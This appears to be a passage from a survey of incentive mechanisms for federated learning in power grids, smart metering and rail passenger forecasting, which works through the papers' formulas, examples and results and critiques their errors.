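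$$\lambda_1\,(\text{error above the minimum}) + \lambda_2\,(\text{total rewards})$$

At the lower level, the owners that accept the reward train the model. The two levels depend on each other because the reward determines who trains, and the training determines the error that the coordinator wants to consider when setting the reward.

To set the reward in advance, the coordinator replaces the unknown error with a theoretical limit on it. For $N$ similar owners and $E$ rounds of training, this limit is proportional to

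$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N s Q E}} + \frac{1}{E}$$

The coordinator can calculate this before training starts. It falls as the owners contribute more or better data, and as they train for more rounds.

The coordinator then sets the reward at $r_i = c_i s_i Q_i$, the lowest amount an owner will accept. A coordinator with full knowledge of types did the same in the two-type example of a contract menu. Owners earn no information rent, and an owner that joins is exactly as well off as one that stays out.

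Lin and colleagues describe owners as strategic, but in their model an owner can only choose which offer to accept, if any. The model assigns $Q_i = 0$ to an owner that cheats, but it doesn't treat cheating as the owner's decision. The rules withhold the reward from anyone who delivers less or worse data than agreed, but they include no way to measure quality. If an honest owner receives 10 and spends 10, one that could submit invented records unnoticed would keep the whole 10. The coordinator would struggle to notice such records because the owners send their updates to one another, and it doesn't need to collect them.

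### Ranking the owners

A limited budget won't pay for everyone, so the coordinator ranks the types of owner. For each type it works out the amount of data that minimizes its total cost and puts that amount back into the cost formula. The result is the preference index, and a lower value is better:

$$\text{PRI}_i = \lambda_1\frac{t_i}{T} + \left(2^{1/3} + 2^{-2/3}\right)\lambda_1^{2/3}\lambda_2^{1/3}\left(\frac{c_i}{Q_i}\right)^{1/3}$$

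Here $t_i$ is the time an owner needs for one round and $T$ is the total time available. Owners score worse if they are slow, because they complete fewer rounds, or if their data are expensive relative to the quality. The coordinator offers a reward only to the best type, so the menu contains a single offer.

Quality appears in the index only because the derivation is inconsistent, with the payment changing from $c_i s_i Q_i$ to $c_i s_i$ partway through. With the original payment, records of half the quality would cost half as much, so the coordinator could buy twice as many for the same money. Quality would then cancel out, and the index would depend only on cost and speed.

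In the simulations, $\lambda_1 = 17{,}885$, $\lambda_2 = 1$ and $T = 30$, so the index is approximately

$$596\,t_i + 1{,}292\left(\frac{c_i}{Q_i}\right)^{1/3}$$

The table shows the index for the five types in the experiment. Type A has a quality of 1, and the other four have a quality of 0.5. The last two columns show the costs printed in the paper and the index those costs would give.

| Type | Time per round | $(c/Q)^{1/3}$ as stated | Index | Printed cost $c$ | Index from printed cost |
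|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3,081 | 1.000 | 3,081 |
| B | 2.5 | 1.7 | 3,688 | 0.597 | 2,862 |
| C | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3,757 | 0.608 | 2,810 |
| D | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4,065 | 0.619 | 2,997 |
| E | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3,777 | 0.630 | 2,588 |

Lin and colleagues rank type A first, although it is the slowest, followed by B, C, E and D. This order matches the stated inputs, but type A comes last if the printed costs are used.

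The cause seems to be an arithmetic error. For type B, the stated input of 1.7 gives a cost of 0.5 × 1.7³, or about 2.46, but the printed 0.597 is 0.5 times the cube root of 1.7. The costs of C, D and E contain the same mistake and should be about 2.92, 3.43 and 4.00.

### The test on a 30-bus grid

Lin and colleagues tested the contract on the IEEE 30-bus system, a standard model of a small grid. One bus's angle serves as the reference, which leaves 29 angles to estimate and makes $H$ a 29 × 29 matrix. They simulated 50 owners, ten of each type, and gave each owner ten records.

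The coordinator had a budget of 100. Under the contract, it hired all ten type A owners and paid each 10 for ten records. These amounts don't quite follow from the theory. With these settings, the formula for the best amount of data gives about 4.3 records per owner. In the model, the coordinator also pays the reward in every round, so the ten rounds that fit in the available time would cost 1,000.

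In one baseline, the same budget went to the owners with the lowest printed costs, and Lin and colleagues say it covered only two. The other baseline learned the matrix from local data alone. The table shows the error of the learned matrix at three levels of measurement noise.

| Method | Owners | Records | Error, no noise | Error, 5% noise | Error, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 10 | 100 | 0.788 | 0.925 | 1.009 |
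| Price-based baseline | 2 | 20 | 33.98 | 35.07 | 21.11 |
| Local data alone | 1 | 10 | 107.90 | 108.00 | 108.07 |

Lin and colleagues call this figure the mean absolute error. That can't be right for the local estimate, because the entries of the true matrix run from roughly −80 to 40 and those of the estimate from roughly −40 to 20, so the average difference could hardly exceed 100. The figures make more sense as mean squared errors, in which case the typical error per entry would be about 0.9 under the contract, 5.8 for the price-based baseline and 10.4 for local data. The baseline's error fell when noise rose from 5% to 10%, which suggests that the error varied a lot from run to run.

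The researchers then simulated 100 random attack scenarios, with false data of magnitude 1 to 10. They tested for attacks using the largest residual, adjusted for each meter's accuracy. With the matrix learned under the contract, this residual was between 0.02 and 0.25 without an attack and between 2.5 and 35 when an attacker falsified data at several buses, so a threshold of 2 separates the two groups. For attacks on a single bus, the residual stayed below 0.205 without an attack and was much larger with one, and the researchers chose a threshold of 0.5. That threshold would have worked for both kinds of attack, which is useful because an operator doesn't know in advance which kind to expect.

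With local data alone, residuals were between 20 and 75 in the tests with several buses and between 15 and 65 in those with one, whether or not there was an attack, so no threshold could separate the two cases. Lin and colleagues describe the results for the price-based baseline as similar, but their graphs for the tests with several buses show residuals that are zero apart from rounding errors, at around $10^{-13}$ without an attack and no more than about $10^{-12}$ with one.

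The standard test should give a residual of zero here for any set of readings, because with 29 readings and 29 unknown angles, the control center can always find angles that fit perfectly. Liu and colleagues' version of the test relies on having more readings than angles. The larger residuals under the contract must come from a different calculation, perhaps one that compares power readings with predictions from separately measured angles, but Lin and colleagues don't describe one. Their results are therefore weak evidence that the standard residual test would work with a learned matrix.

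### Ten owners against two

The amount of data can explain the difference in model error. Each row of the matrix has 29 unknown entries, and each record provides one equation for that row, so at least 29 records are needed to determine it. The contract's ten owners had 100 records together, while the two baselines had 20 and 10 records. Without noise, any scheme that hired three owners with varied enough records could have learned the matrix, whether it chose them by index, by price or at random.

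The result therefore depends on why the price-based baseline hired only two owners, and the paper includes no calculation of this. The baseline would not have been short of data under either the printed or the corrected costs. Under the printed costs, a type B owner needs about 3 to cover ten records, and a budget of 100 would pay for all the owners of types B, C and D and two of type E, a total of 32 owners with 320 records. Under the corrected costs, type A is the cheapest, so a coordinator that looked only at price would hire the same ten owners as the contract.

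It is also unclear what the baseline represents. Lin and colleagues attribute it to *Implementation of a price-driven demand response in a distributed energy system* (Niu, Tian and colleagues, 2020), a paper on using prices to change when customers consume energy, but label it "random" contract in their results table. For the local baseline, they cite Li and colleagues, whose defender calculates the new matrix from known changes and doesn't have to learn it from data.

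The simulated owners joined whenever the reward covered their cost, and none could hide its type. If they could, and the printed costs were right, all 40 owners of the other types would want the offer meant for type A. They would receive 10 for records that cost them about 3, unless the coordinator could tell that the quality was only half of what it had paid for.

Finally, the formulas require each owner's records to cover all 29 buses, because every owner fits the whole matrix to its own data. Owners of the same type are therefore interchangeable. On a real grid, a utility would mostly have readings from its own substations, and it might be the only one able to supply them. A coordinator that needed those readings would have to deal with that utility regardless of its rank, and the utility could demand much more than its cost.

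### Later schemes for grid security

*Clustered Federated Learning for Generalizable FDIA Detection in Smart Grids* (2025), a study of federated detection of false data, cites Lin and colleagues' contract alongside detectors for solar farms and distribution networks. Later work on incentives has turned to related problems, such as network intrusions and abnormal electricity use.

*FedPot* (Albaseer, Abdi and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an electricity retailer pay small suppliers, such as households that sell solar power, to help train an intrusion detector. The suppliers run honeypots, decoy systems that imitate real equipment to attract attackers and record what they do. Each supplier trains the detector on its own logs and sends the retailer an update.

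Albaseer and colleagues start from a contract menu with hidden types, individual rationality and incentive compatibility. They then drop the menu, partly because the same data can be worth less late in training than at the beginning. The retailer instead divides a fixed budget in each round according to what the suppliers have contributed.

It chooses suppliers by the quality they claim for their data, measured by how much of the full range of traffic their records cover. Before averaging the updates, it can test each one on its own data and give the better ones more weight. This deals with false claims in a way that Lin and colleagues' contract does not. The test data won't contain new kinds of attack, so Albaseer and colleagues suggest judging these at first by expert rules and by asking trusted suppliers to confirm them, then adding them to the test data.

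The payment formula does little to reward good work, however. If $w_m$ is supplier $m$'s weight in the average, its share of the budget is

$$\frac{e^{w_m}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}$$

The weights add up to 1, so the exponentials are all close together. Suppose seven of eight suppliers send equally good updates and the eighth sends a worthless one with a weight of zero. The eighth still receives 11.0% of the budget, compared with 12.7% for each of the others. Albaseer and colleagues also mention a minimum quality for receiving any reward, and that minimum would have to provide nearly all of the incentive to do good work. The formula also doesn't guarantee that a supplier's share covers its costs.

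The researchers tested the detector on several datasets, including traffic that uses IEC 104, a protocol for controlling grid equipment. Some simulated suppliers claimed to have high-quality data but uploaded corrupted models. The table shows the results when suppliers had different kinds of data.

| Basis for weighting updates | Attacks detected: all honest | Attacks detected: some malicious | Normal traffic recognized: all honest | Normal traffic recognized: some malicious |
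|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | 81.2% | 28.2% | 63.1% | 25.1% |
| Claimed quality | 86.0% | 23.8% | 86.2% | 37.4% |
| Tested quality | 92.7% | 87.3% | 85.3% | 83.6% |

Testing the updates protected the detector well, while relying on claims was about as bad as counting records. When some suppliers were malicious, even the best version mistook about 16% of normal traffic for attacks, probably too many false alarms for a busy control room. The suppliers followed a script, so the gains come from how the retailer weights updates, not from any response to payment.

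*Collaborative Optimization Federated Learning Framework, Data Two-dimensional Decomposition Strategy* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting abnormal electricity use. The method separates customers' consumption data into broad patterns and finer, more sensitive detail. A leader-follower game then determines how strongly to protect each power company's data, which is meant to make companies willing to share more valuable information. Wang, Gong and colleagues report better detection on a dataset of abnormal use.

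Outside the power sector, *Contribution-based Federated Learning in Cybersecurity* (Sharma, Agrawal and Singh, 2026) models competing firms that train a shared attack detector. How well it works depends on how many firms take part and on the quality of each firm's own contribution. The paper finds that this dependence can reduce free-riding even among competitors.

Participants may also leave as a group, which a contract that considers each owner separately cannot prevent. *Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem* (2026) examines this risk with four simulated organizations that train an intrusion detector. Dividing the reward by amount of data gave 48% of it to a cloud provider. Paying each organization according to the loss from removing it gave too little to another member, whose records covered unusual attacks. That member and the cloud provider could have built a strong detector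 without the other two. The proposed remedy, the least core, divides the reward so that the group with the most to gain from leaving gains as little as possible. Lin and colleagues' ten type A owners would have an even stronger reason to leave, since they are paid only enough to cover their costs and could learn the matrix and sell the detection service themselves.

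## Pricing energy data from smart-meter owners

A company that wants to train a model on household electricity use can't bargain with every home separately, but it can announce a payment and let each household decide how much to contribute. *Secure and Efficient Federated Learning for Smart Grid with Edge-Cloud Collaboration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a scheme of this kind. An energy service provider coordinates the training, and the participants own the data from smart meters and appliances. Training uses both the cloud and edge servers closer to the homes, which reduces communication.

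Su and colleagues treat the payment as two linked optimization problems, one for the provider and one for the data owners.

### Working out the payment backwards

*A Service-Oriented Adaptive Hierarchical Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Cao, Gao and Huang, 2025) solves a general leader-follower game that also suits smart meters. The coordinator announces a total budget $\tau$ and divides it among the owners in proportion to their data. If owner $m$ contributes $d_m$ out of a total of $D$, its payoff is

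$$u_m = \frac{d_m}{D}\,\tau - P_m d_m - E_m$$

where $P_m$ is its cost per unit of data and $E_m$ is its fixed cost of taking part. The coordinator's payoff is the value of the model minus the budget:

$$U = \lambda\alpha \ln(1 + \beta D) - \tau$$

The logarithm makes each extra unit of data worth less than the one before. The product $\lambda\alpha$ sets the monetary value of accuracy, and $\beta$ sets how quickly data improve the model.

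Backward induction starts with the owners, who move last.

1. Each owner adds data until another unit would bring in only as much extra payment as it costs, so $\tau(D - d_m)/D^2 = P_m$.
2. Adding up this condition for all $M$ owners gives the total they will supply, $D = (M-1)\tau / \sum P$.
3. The coordinator puts this total into its own payoff and finds the best budget, $\tau = \lambda\alpha - \sum P / (\beta(M-1))$.

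Suppose three households can supply meter readings by the month. Each month of readings costs household A €2 in effort and lost privacy, and costs B and C €3 each. Let $\lambda\alpha$ be €100 and $\beta$ be 0.2, and ignore fixed costs for now. The best budget is 100 − 8/0.4 = €80, which buys 20 months of readings.

| Household | Cost per month of readings | Contribution | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
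| A | €2 | 10 months | €40 | €20 |
| B | €3 | 5 months | €20 | €5 |
| C | €3 | 5 months | €20 | €5 |

The provider gains 100 × ln 5 − 80, or about €80.94. It pays €4 per month of readings, and this rate doesn't depend on the budget, because a larger budget attracts proportionally more data. A household with a cost of €4 or more would contribute nothing at this rate.

Competition among owners keeps the rate low, and with many owners it falls almost to their cost. If 1,000 identical households shared a budget of €80,000, each would receive €80 and spend €79.92 of it on supplying the data. The remaining 8 cents would probably not compensate a household for the time spent reading a consent form. The fixed cost $E_m$ drops out of the calculation in step 1, so the formula can assign a contribution to a household that would be better off not taking part. The formula also does not work with a single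 owner, who would collect the whole budget for a token contribution.

The solution also makes the strong assumptions that every household maximizes its own payoff and correctly predicts what the others will contribute, and that the provider correctly predicts the result.

### Scoring readings from households that differ

This formula pays the same for a month of readings whatever they contain. But households vary widely. One charges a car at night, another exports solar power at noon, and a third is empty for half the year. *Electrical Load Forecasting over Multihop Smart Metering Networks with Federated Learning* (Rahman, Moriano and Khan, 2025) identifies these differences as the reason federated methods struggle to forecast household demand.

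Su and colleagues therefore include a step that evaluates each owner's local data to account for such differences. In the example, suppose the provider multiplies each household's contribution by a quality score, and C scores 0.5 while A and B score 1. C must then supply two months of readings to earn credit for one, so its cost per credited month is €6. With C in the group, the provider would pay at most €5.50 per credited month, so C drops out. With A and B left, the best budget is €75, which buys 15 months. A's profit rises from €20 to €27 and B's from €5 to €12 because they face less competition.

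Whether the provider should want C to leave depends on what the score measures. A score that favors typical households would help a model of average demand but drive away the few homes with heat pumps whose habits may become common in ten years. Rahman and colleagues avoid part of this problem by training a model that adapts to each meter, which forecast demand better than existing methods in simulations with real-world data. They didn't pay anyone, so the results don't show which households would supply data at a given price.

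### Learning a price by trial and error

The exact solution requires the provider to know every owner's cost. In Cao and colleagues' algorithm, owners report their costs, the provider announces a budget, and each owner uses that budget to work out how much to contribute.

A household can profit from lying about its cost. If household A reports a cost of €1, the provider raises the budget to €82.50. Households B and C infer from this budget that competition is fiercer than it is, and cut their contributions from 5 months of data each to about 3.4. A contributes almost as much as before, and its profit rises from €20 to about €29. The provider's gain falls from €80.94 to about €64. A contract menu would remove the benefit of lying, but designing a good one requires knowing how common each type of household is.

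Su and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead, because in practice the provider lacks several kinds of private information about each user. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, observes the results and gradually shifts towards the actions that have worked well. In the example, a provider that tried budgets of €60, €80 and €100 would gain €78.63, €80.94 and €79.18 respectively, and could pick the best of the three without knowing anyone's costs. These gains are so close that random changes in model accuracy could hide the difference, although choosing the wrong budget would cost the provider little.

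Their algorithm has two layers, which presumably correspond to the two optimization problems. Tu and colleagues describe a similar, earlier design in which a cloud server announces a reward and each device then chooses how much data to train on, given the reward and the other devices' choices. In the two-layer algorithm, the provider's program would thus learn which payments attract useful contributions, and the owners' programs would learn which contributions are worth making at a given payment.

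Su and colleagues report that in simulations the scheme encouraged owners to share high-quality updates and made communication more efficient. Simulated owners that learn test an incentive better than ones that follow a script, because they can respond to the payment. But they still pursue the payoffs that the researchers gave them, while a real household might ignore a payment of a few euros or refuse to share at any price.

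As with contract menus, participants have a reason to hide what they would accept if the coordinator learns from their responses. An owner that supplies much of the data could withhold it in early rounds so that only high payments appeared to be effective. A company managing the meters of an entire housing estate might be able to do this, but one household among thousands couldn't.

### What a learning layer observes and chooses

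Cao and colleagues calculate the coordinator's budget with the formulas above and use reinforcement learning one level further down, where each data owner hires between 5 and 20 workers to collect data. Each worker is a separate learning program.

- It observes how tired all the workers are and how much of the owner's budget remains.
- It chooses whether to continue collecting data or stop.
- If it continues, it receives a share of the remaining budget and a participation bonus, minus a penalty for fatigue. If it stops, it pays a fixed penalty.

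Each owner then searches for the budget that makes its workers collect the required amount of data. The owner reports the resulting cost per unit to the coordinator, which recalculates its own budget. In a test with several owners, one dropped out after the first round because its calculated contribution was negative. The others' choices stabilized after about ten rounds.

The penalty for stopping makes the test less informative about voluntary participation, because a household that declines to share its readings doesn't normally pay a fine. The fatigue formula also seems to contain an error. Cao and colleagues intend fatigue to rise with a worker's data contribution, but with the published settings it falls from about 0.1 to almost zero as the contribution rises from 0 to 1.

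The researchers compared the method with a fixed price of 10 per unit of data and with random prices between 0 and 10. The method gave the coordinator a substantially higher payoff than either alternative. Adding owners increased both this payoff and the amount of data without raising the budget much. The researchers set the fixed price in advance and didn't search for the best one, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of learning. They used standard image datasets and compared budgets, payoffs and data volumes, but not model accuracy.

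Trial and error can also take many rounds, and each one tests a price on real customers. *Learning-Based Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking with Application to Demand-Side Energy Management* (Cianchi, Rahimi Baghbadorani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for electricity tariffs. A grid operator adjusts its prices while estimating how customers respond from their behavior. Cianchi and colleagues prove that the tariff converges to an equilibrium. In simulations using real-world data, their method needed far fewer interactions with customers than the leading alternative. The operator sells electricity and can see how much its customers use, whereas a data buyer would find it harder to see what it had received.

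A provider could also plan for uncertainty instead of learning. *Robust Incentive Mechanism of Federated Learning for Data Quality Uncertainty* (Yang) keeps the leader-follower game but represents each owner's data quality as a range of possible values. The scheme in *Adaptive incentive for cross-silo federated learning* (2023) needs no outside buyer. Organizations choose what fraction of their data to use in each period, and those that contribute less compensate those that contribute more.

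### Owners that copy what pays

Leader-follower games assume that owners calculate their best response. *A Dynamic Incentive Mechanism for Smart Grid Data Sharing* (2023) assumes only that they learn and imitate, gradually moving towards whichever choice has given higher payoffs. Economists call this bounded rationality and study it with evolutionary games.

The model has two data centers, A and B, that can share data with each other. It involves no federated learning. Let $x$ be the probability that A shares and $y$ the probability that B does. The equation for A is

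$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\bigl[\,y\,a_1E_2 + N_1 + kC_1 - C_1\,\bigr]$$

$E_2$ is the amount of data B can share, and $a_1$ measures how well those data complement A's own. $N_1$ is the value of a better reputation, $C_1$ is A's cost of sharing, and $k$ is the fraction of that cost that a platform refunds. The bracket is A's average payoff from sharing. A gets a payoff of zero if it keeps its data, so sharing becomes more likely when the bracket is positive and less likely when it is negative. The equation for B has the same form.

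The outcome depends on each center's net cost, $C - kC - N$, which is its cost $C$ minus the refund $kC$ and the gain in reputation $N$.

- If the net cost is higher than the value of the other center's data for both centers, sharing dies out.
- If it is positive but below that value for both, the outcome depends on the starting point. Sharing spreads if it is common enough at the start and dies out if it is rare.
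- If it is negative for both, sharing spreads from any starting point above zero.

The researchers simulated three refund levels, starting from a 30% chance of sharing. The costs were 25 for A and 30 for B, and each gained 6 in reputation. B's data were worth 6 to A, and A's were worth 5.4 to B. These settings give the net costs below.

| Refund | A's net cost | B's net cost | Result of the simulation |
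|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11.5 | 15 | Sharing dies out quickly |
| 60% | 4 | 6 | Sharing dies out more slowly |
| 90% | −3.5 | −3 | Both centers share |

With a 60% refund, sharing is worthwhile for A if B also shares, but it is never worthwhile for B, so B stops sharing and A eventually does too. With a 75% refund, B would want to share if A's probability of sharing were above 28%, and A would want to share if B's were above 4%. Both would therefore move towards sharing if each started with a 30% probability of sharing.

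The proposed mechanism raises the incentive until participation passes a threshold, then withdraws outside support. But the threshold depends on the refund. In this example, both centers would stop sharing if the refund later fell below 62%, even if both had been sharing until then, so the platform would have to keep paying.

The refund might not be worth paying. At a 90% refund, the platform pays 49.5 of the 55 that sharing costs the centers, and the centers gain 23.4 in data and reputation. The subsidy makes sense only if other people benefit too, for example through a more reliable grid.

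The model also leaves out free-riding, because a center that keeps its data gets nothing even when the other center shares its own. That assumption would be realistic in federated learning only if the coordinator could withhold the trained model from participants that didn't contribute. The simulation solves the equations for chosen numbers and uses no meter readings, so it can't show whether sharing would improve a forecast.

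### Penalties and bargaining on a blockchain

A high payment may attract owners who send harmful updates. He, Luo and colleagues (2023) address this risk in *A Game Theory-Based Incentive Mechanism for Collaborative Security of Federated Learning*, where energy departments train the model and a supervisory committee checks their updates. A department can poison its update, and the committee can misreport the result of a check. Smart contracts, blockchain programs that carry out agreed rules automatically, apply the incentives.

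He and colleagues prove that their mechanism can lead to a Nash equilibrium in which both sides behave honestly. They also report that the mechanism reduces malicious behavior even when the checks are not very accurate.

Suppose a department gains 10 by cheating, and the check catches 30% of bad updates. A penalty above 33.3 makes cheating unprofitable on average. If the check also wrongly flags 10% of honest updates, the penalty has to exceed 50, because cheating raises the risk of a penalty by only 20 percentage points. An honest department would then lose more than 5 per round on average from false alarms, and would need at least that much extra payment to stay.

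The proof by He and colleagues requires departments and committee members to respond to payoffs. Although the researchers describe poisoning as malicious, the departments in their game act strategically, so the penalty might not deter an attacker determined to cause a blackout.

*SC-NBTI* (2025) also uses smart contracts but replaces competition with bargaining. Data providers state the lowest payment they would accept and how much data they hold. The scheme then looks for the agreement that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over having no deal, called the Nash bargaining solution. If one provider's data are worth €10 to the buyer and cost €4 to supply, the product at price $p$ is $(10-p)(p-4)$, which is highest at €7, where the two sides gain equally. Finding the exact solution for many providers takes too much computation, so SC-NBTI selects providers with an approximate method.

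On the Fashion-MNIST images, SC-NBTI achieved 5.89% higher accuracy than a reinforcement-learning scheme and needed fewer training rounds. It also differs from that scheme in how it selects providers and compresses their updates, so the gain may not come from the bargained payments.

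## Contribution scores for passenger forecasting on high-speed rail

A contribution score can determine whose updates enter the shared model and who receives the result. *SI-ChainFL* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to forecasting passenger surges at Chinese high-speed rail stations, so that staff can prepare for crowding on holidays or in extreme weather.

Stations hold train and passenger counts and advance ticket sales figures, while weather offices hold records of temperature, wind speed and general conditions. Privacy rules make it hard to combine the two. *A railway monitoring data sharing incentive scheme*, which proposes reputation-based rewards, also describes severe "data silos" in the railway industry that threaten safety.

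In SI-ChainFL, stations and weather offices train the model, and a committee of validators scores and votes on their updates. The validators record the outcome on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. No single coordinator combines the updates, so training doesn't depend on one machine.

### What the score rewards

Zhao and colleagues calculate Shapley values from a value function with three parts:

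$$v(S) = \lambda_{\text{Acc}}\,v_{\text{Acc}}(S) + \lambda_{\text{Div}}\,v_{\text{Div}}(S) + \lambda_{\text{Qua}}\,v_{\text{Qua}}(S)$$

Here $S$ is a group of participants, and the three weights add up to 1.

Rare-event accuracy, $v_{\text{Acc}}$, measures how well the group's model predicts surges in a validation set, which is test data that the validators hold. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here, because a model that never predicted a surge would be right on most days. Zhao and colleagues combine two other measures:

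- The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes what share of alarms are correct and what share of surges the model catches. They rescale it so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1.
- The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how closely alarms match actual surges. They use the best value the model can reach while keeping false alarms below a set limit, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

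Suppose surges occur on 5% of days, the area is 0.43 and the coefficient is 0.28. The rescaled figures are 0.40 and 0.64, and with equal weights their geometric mean is about 0.51. The validators repeat this for each scenario and take the geometric mean of the results. If the model scored 0.51 on holidays but 0.02 in storms, the overall score would be 0.10, compared with 0.27 for an ordinary average. A station with good storm records could therefore raise the overall score a lot.

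Diversity, $v_{\text{Div}}$, is 1 minus the average similarity between the participants' summaries of their data. Suppose stations A and B have a similarity of 0.95, and C has a similarity of 0.60 to each of them. A and C together have a diversity of 0.40. Adding B reduces it to 0.28, even though A and C still contribute all the same records. C receives about three-quarters of the credit for diversity.

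The data quality score, $v_{\text{Qua}}$, falls as the share of missing values, outliers and mistimed records rises, and when a participant's labels differ from the shared model's predictions. This can penalize stations for recording the unexpected surges that the forecast is meant to predict, since a surge is likely to look like an outlier. If the model gave a surge a 5% chance and it happened, the squared difference between label and prediction is 0.90, compared with 0.0025 for an ordinary day with the same forecast. A station with many such surges could lose credit for quality while gaining it for rare-event accuracy.

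A participant's score is the weighted sum of its Shapley values for the three parts, so its rank depends on weights that the designer chooses. Such choices can matter a great deal. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) scores participants separately on how they affect a model's accuracy, fairness, tolerance of noise and resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, and finds that the rankings differ dramatically across the four measures.

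Zhao and colleagues also discount older rounds. After each round, the validators update the running score $\Phi_i$ with the new Shapley value $\phi_i$:

$$\Phi_i \leftarrow \gamma\,\Phi_i + (1-\gamma)\,\phi_i$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a participant that stops contributing loses about 65% of its score in ten rounds. The score discounts older updates because surge forecasts depend heavily on recent conditions. But the discount depends on the age of the update, not of the data, so a station that trains on two-year-old records in the latest round still gets full credit for timeliness.

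### Grouping participants to save computation

In the main experiments, 70 of 100 participants train in each round. An exact Shapley calculation would need values for about $10^{21}$ groups. Zhao and colleagues reduce the work as follows:

1. The validators keep every surge in the validation set but only a limited number of ordinary days.
2. They apply each participant's update to the current model separately. The update gains credit if it pushes the predictions for hard-to-spot surges above the alarm threshold, and loses credit if it does the same for ordinary days.
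3. They keep the participants with the largest effects separate and merge the rest into one virtual participant.
4. They estimate Shapley values from a random sample of joining orders.
5. They divide the virtual participant's value among its members according to each member's effect on surge predictions.

Nine separate participants and one virtual one can form only 1,023 groups. The pseudocode differs from this description because it puts the most influential participants in one group and merges the others by similarity.

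The method took one-eighth of the time of ordinary random sampling on the rail data and about half the time on two sets of photographs. Zhao and colleagues don't report how closely the resulting scores match exact Shapley values.

A difference is likely because the formulas for the grouped calculation cover only the effect on surge predictions and leave out diversity and data quality. They also estimate a group's prediction by adding up the changes that each member's update causes on its own, which gives too much credit to duplicate data.

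Suppose the model gives a surge a probability of 0.3 and the alarm threshold is 0.5. Two stations send identical updates, each of which alone would raise the probability to 0.6, or 0.1 above the threshold. The formula puts their combined prediction at 0.9, which is 0.4 above the threshold, and credits each station with 0.2. But the average of two identical updates is the same update, so the actual prediction is still 0.6 and each station should get 0.05.

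The underlying problem, as Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rewarding the Heroes*, is that calculating a Shapley value is pointless when participants' values simply add up, because each participant then adds the same amount in every joining order. Zhao and colleagues' alarm threshold preserves some dependence on the order, but not enough to detect the duplicates in this example.

Cheng and colleagues also group participants, but by the direction of their updates. They combine the updates of different groups and measure how much each combination reduces the model's error on validation data. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.93 with the exact one. On chest X-rays, the calculation took under 15 seconds, compared with more than five hours for a sampling method. Within each group, however, a separate formula divides the credit. At the settings they used, it gives an outstanding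 member 148 times as much as an average one.

### Votes that decide who receives the model

Each validator votes yes or no on each update. A participant enters the average if

$$\psi(\Phi_i) \times (\text{share of votes in favor}) \ge \zeta$$

where $\psi$ converts the score into a voting weight and $\zeta$ is the threshold. For example, suppose $\psi$ leaves the score unchanged and the threshold is 0.5. A participant with a score of 0.8 and 75% of the votes gets 0.6 and enters. One with a score of 0.4 stays out even if the vote is unanimous.

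The validators give higher-scoring participants more weight in the average and send the new model only to participants included in that average. According to Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, many other blockchain schemes reward participants with tokens, which are digital credits they can trade. The model may well be worth more than tokens to a station that needs a forecast.

Offering the final model as a reward also attracts free-riders. Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, observe that it gives parties without data a reason to fabricate updates. SI-ChainFL addresses this by making participants qualify again in every round. Unlike accuracy shaping, it gives a participant either the full model or nothing.

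The published procedure may not stop excluded participants from getting the model. The validators broadcast a block that contains the new model, and on a typical blockchain every participant receives a copy of the ledger. To prevent this, the validators would have to encrypt the model, or store it elsewhere and control access.

Exclusion could also become permanent for an honest station. A participant has to start each round from the current model, which an excluded station doesn't have. If it trains from an older one, its next update will probably match the other updates less closely and score lower. The 30% of participants that the system doesn't select in a given round would have the same problem unless they received the model some other way.

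Weather offices need a different reward because a forecast of passenger numbers is little use to them. The system also requires each participant to train such a forecast on its own records, which weather offices can't do because they have no passenger counts.

### Accuracy and forecast errors

The rail data come from a Chengdu technology company's platform. They cover daily arrivals and departures at 108 stations over 731 days, from January 2023 to December 2024, with matching weather records. Because the counts are daily totals, they can show which holidays were busy but not which hours were crowded. The stations' records were already in one place, so the experiment simulates separate owners.

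Simulated free-riders copied updates from earlier rounds and sent them as their own. Poisoners trained on false labels. The table shows accuracy on the rail data for SI-ChainFL and five of the seven methods that Zhao and colleagues compared it with.

| Dishonest participants | Plain averaging | P2FMS | FedEdge | RAGA | FLTrust | SI-ChainFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% free-riding | 69.09% | 94.85% | 92.21% | 91.49% | 90.89% | 93.33% |
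| 50% free-riding | 43.00% | 53.25% | 92.18% | 82.62% | 85.85% | 92.52% |
| 90% free-riding | 10.64% | 15.56% | 87.91% | 65.83% | 77.10% | 88.63% |
| 10% poisoning | 89.29% | 92.59% | 87.14% | 90.49% | 91.72% | 90.89% |
| 50% poisoning | 3.93% | 14.56% | 91.69% | 76.69% | 80.65% | 86.61% |
| 90% poisoning | 2.00% | 12.56% | 9.93% | 75.26% | 79.99% | 89.38% |

SI-ChainFL has its clearest advantage under 90% poisoning, where it beats FLTrust by 9 percentage points and RAGA by 14. RAGA replaces the average of the updates with their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Zuo, Yan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning With Adaptivity to Data Heterogeneity* that RAGA works if malicious participants hold less than half the data, so the 90% test is well outside its guarantee.

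Other methods do slightly better than SI-ChainFL when few participants are dishonest. P2FMS, designed for bursts of traffic, performs best with 10% free-riding, and P2FMS and FLTrust both beat SI-ChainFL with 10% poisoning. FedEdge nearly matches SI-ChainFL at every level of free-riding and beats it with 50% poisoning. FedEdge was designed for speed and uses nearby servers to combine updates in stages, so a system may not need contribution scores to withstand this kind of free-riding.

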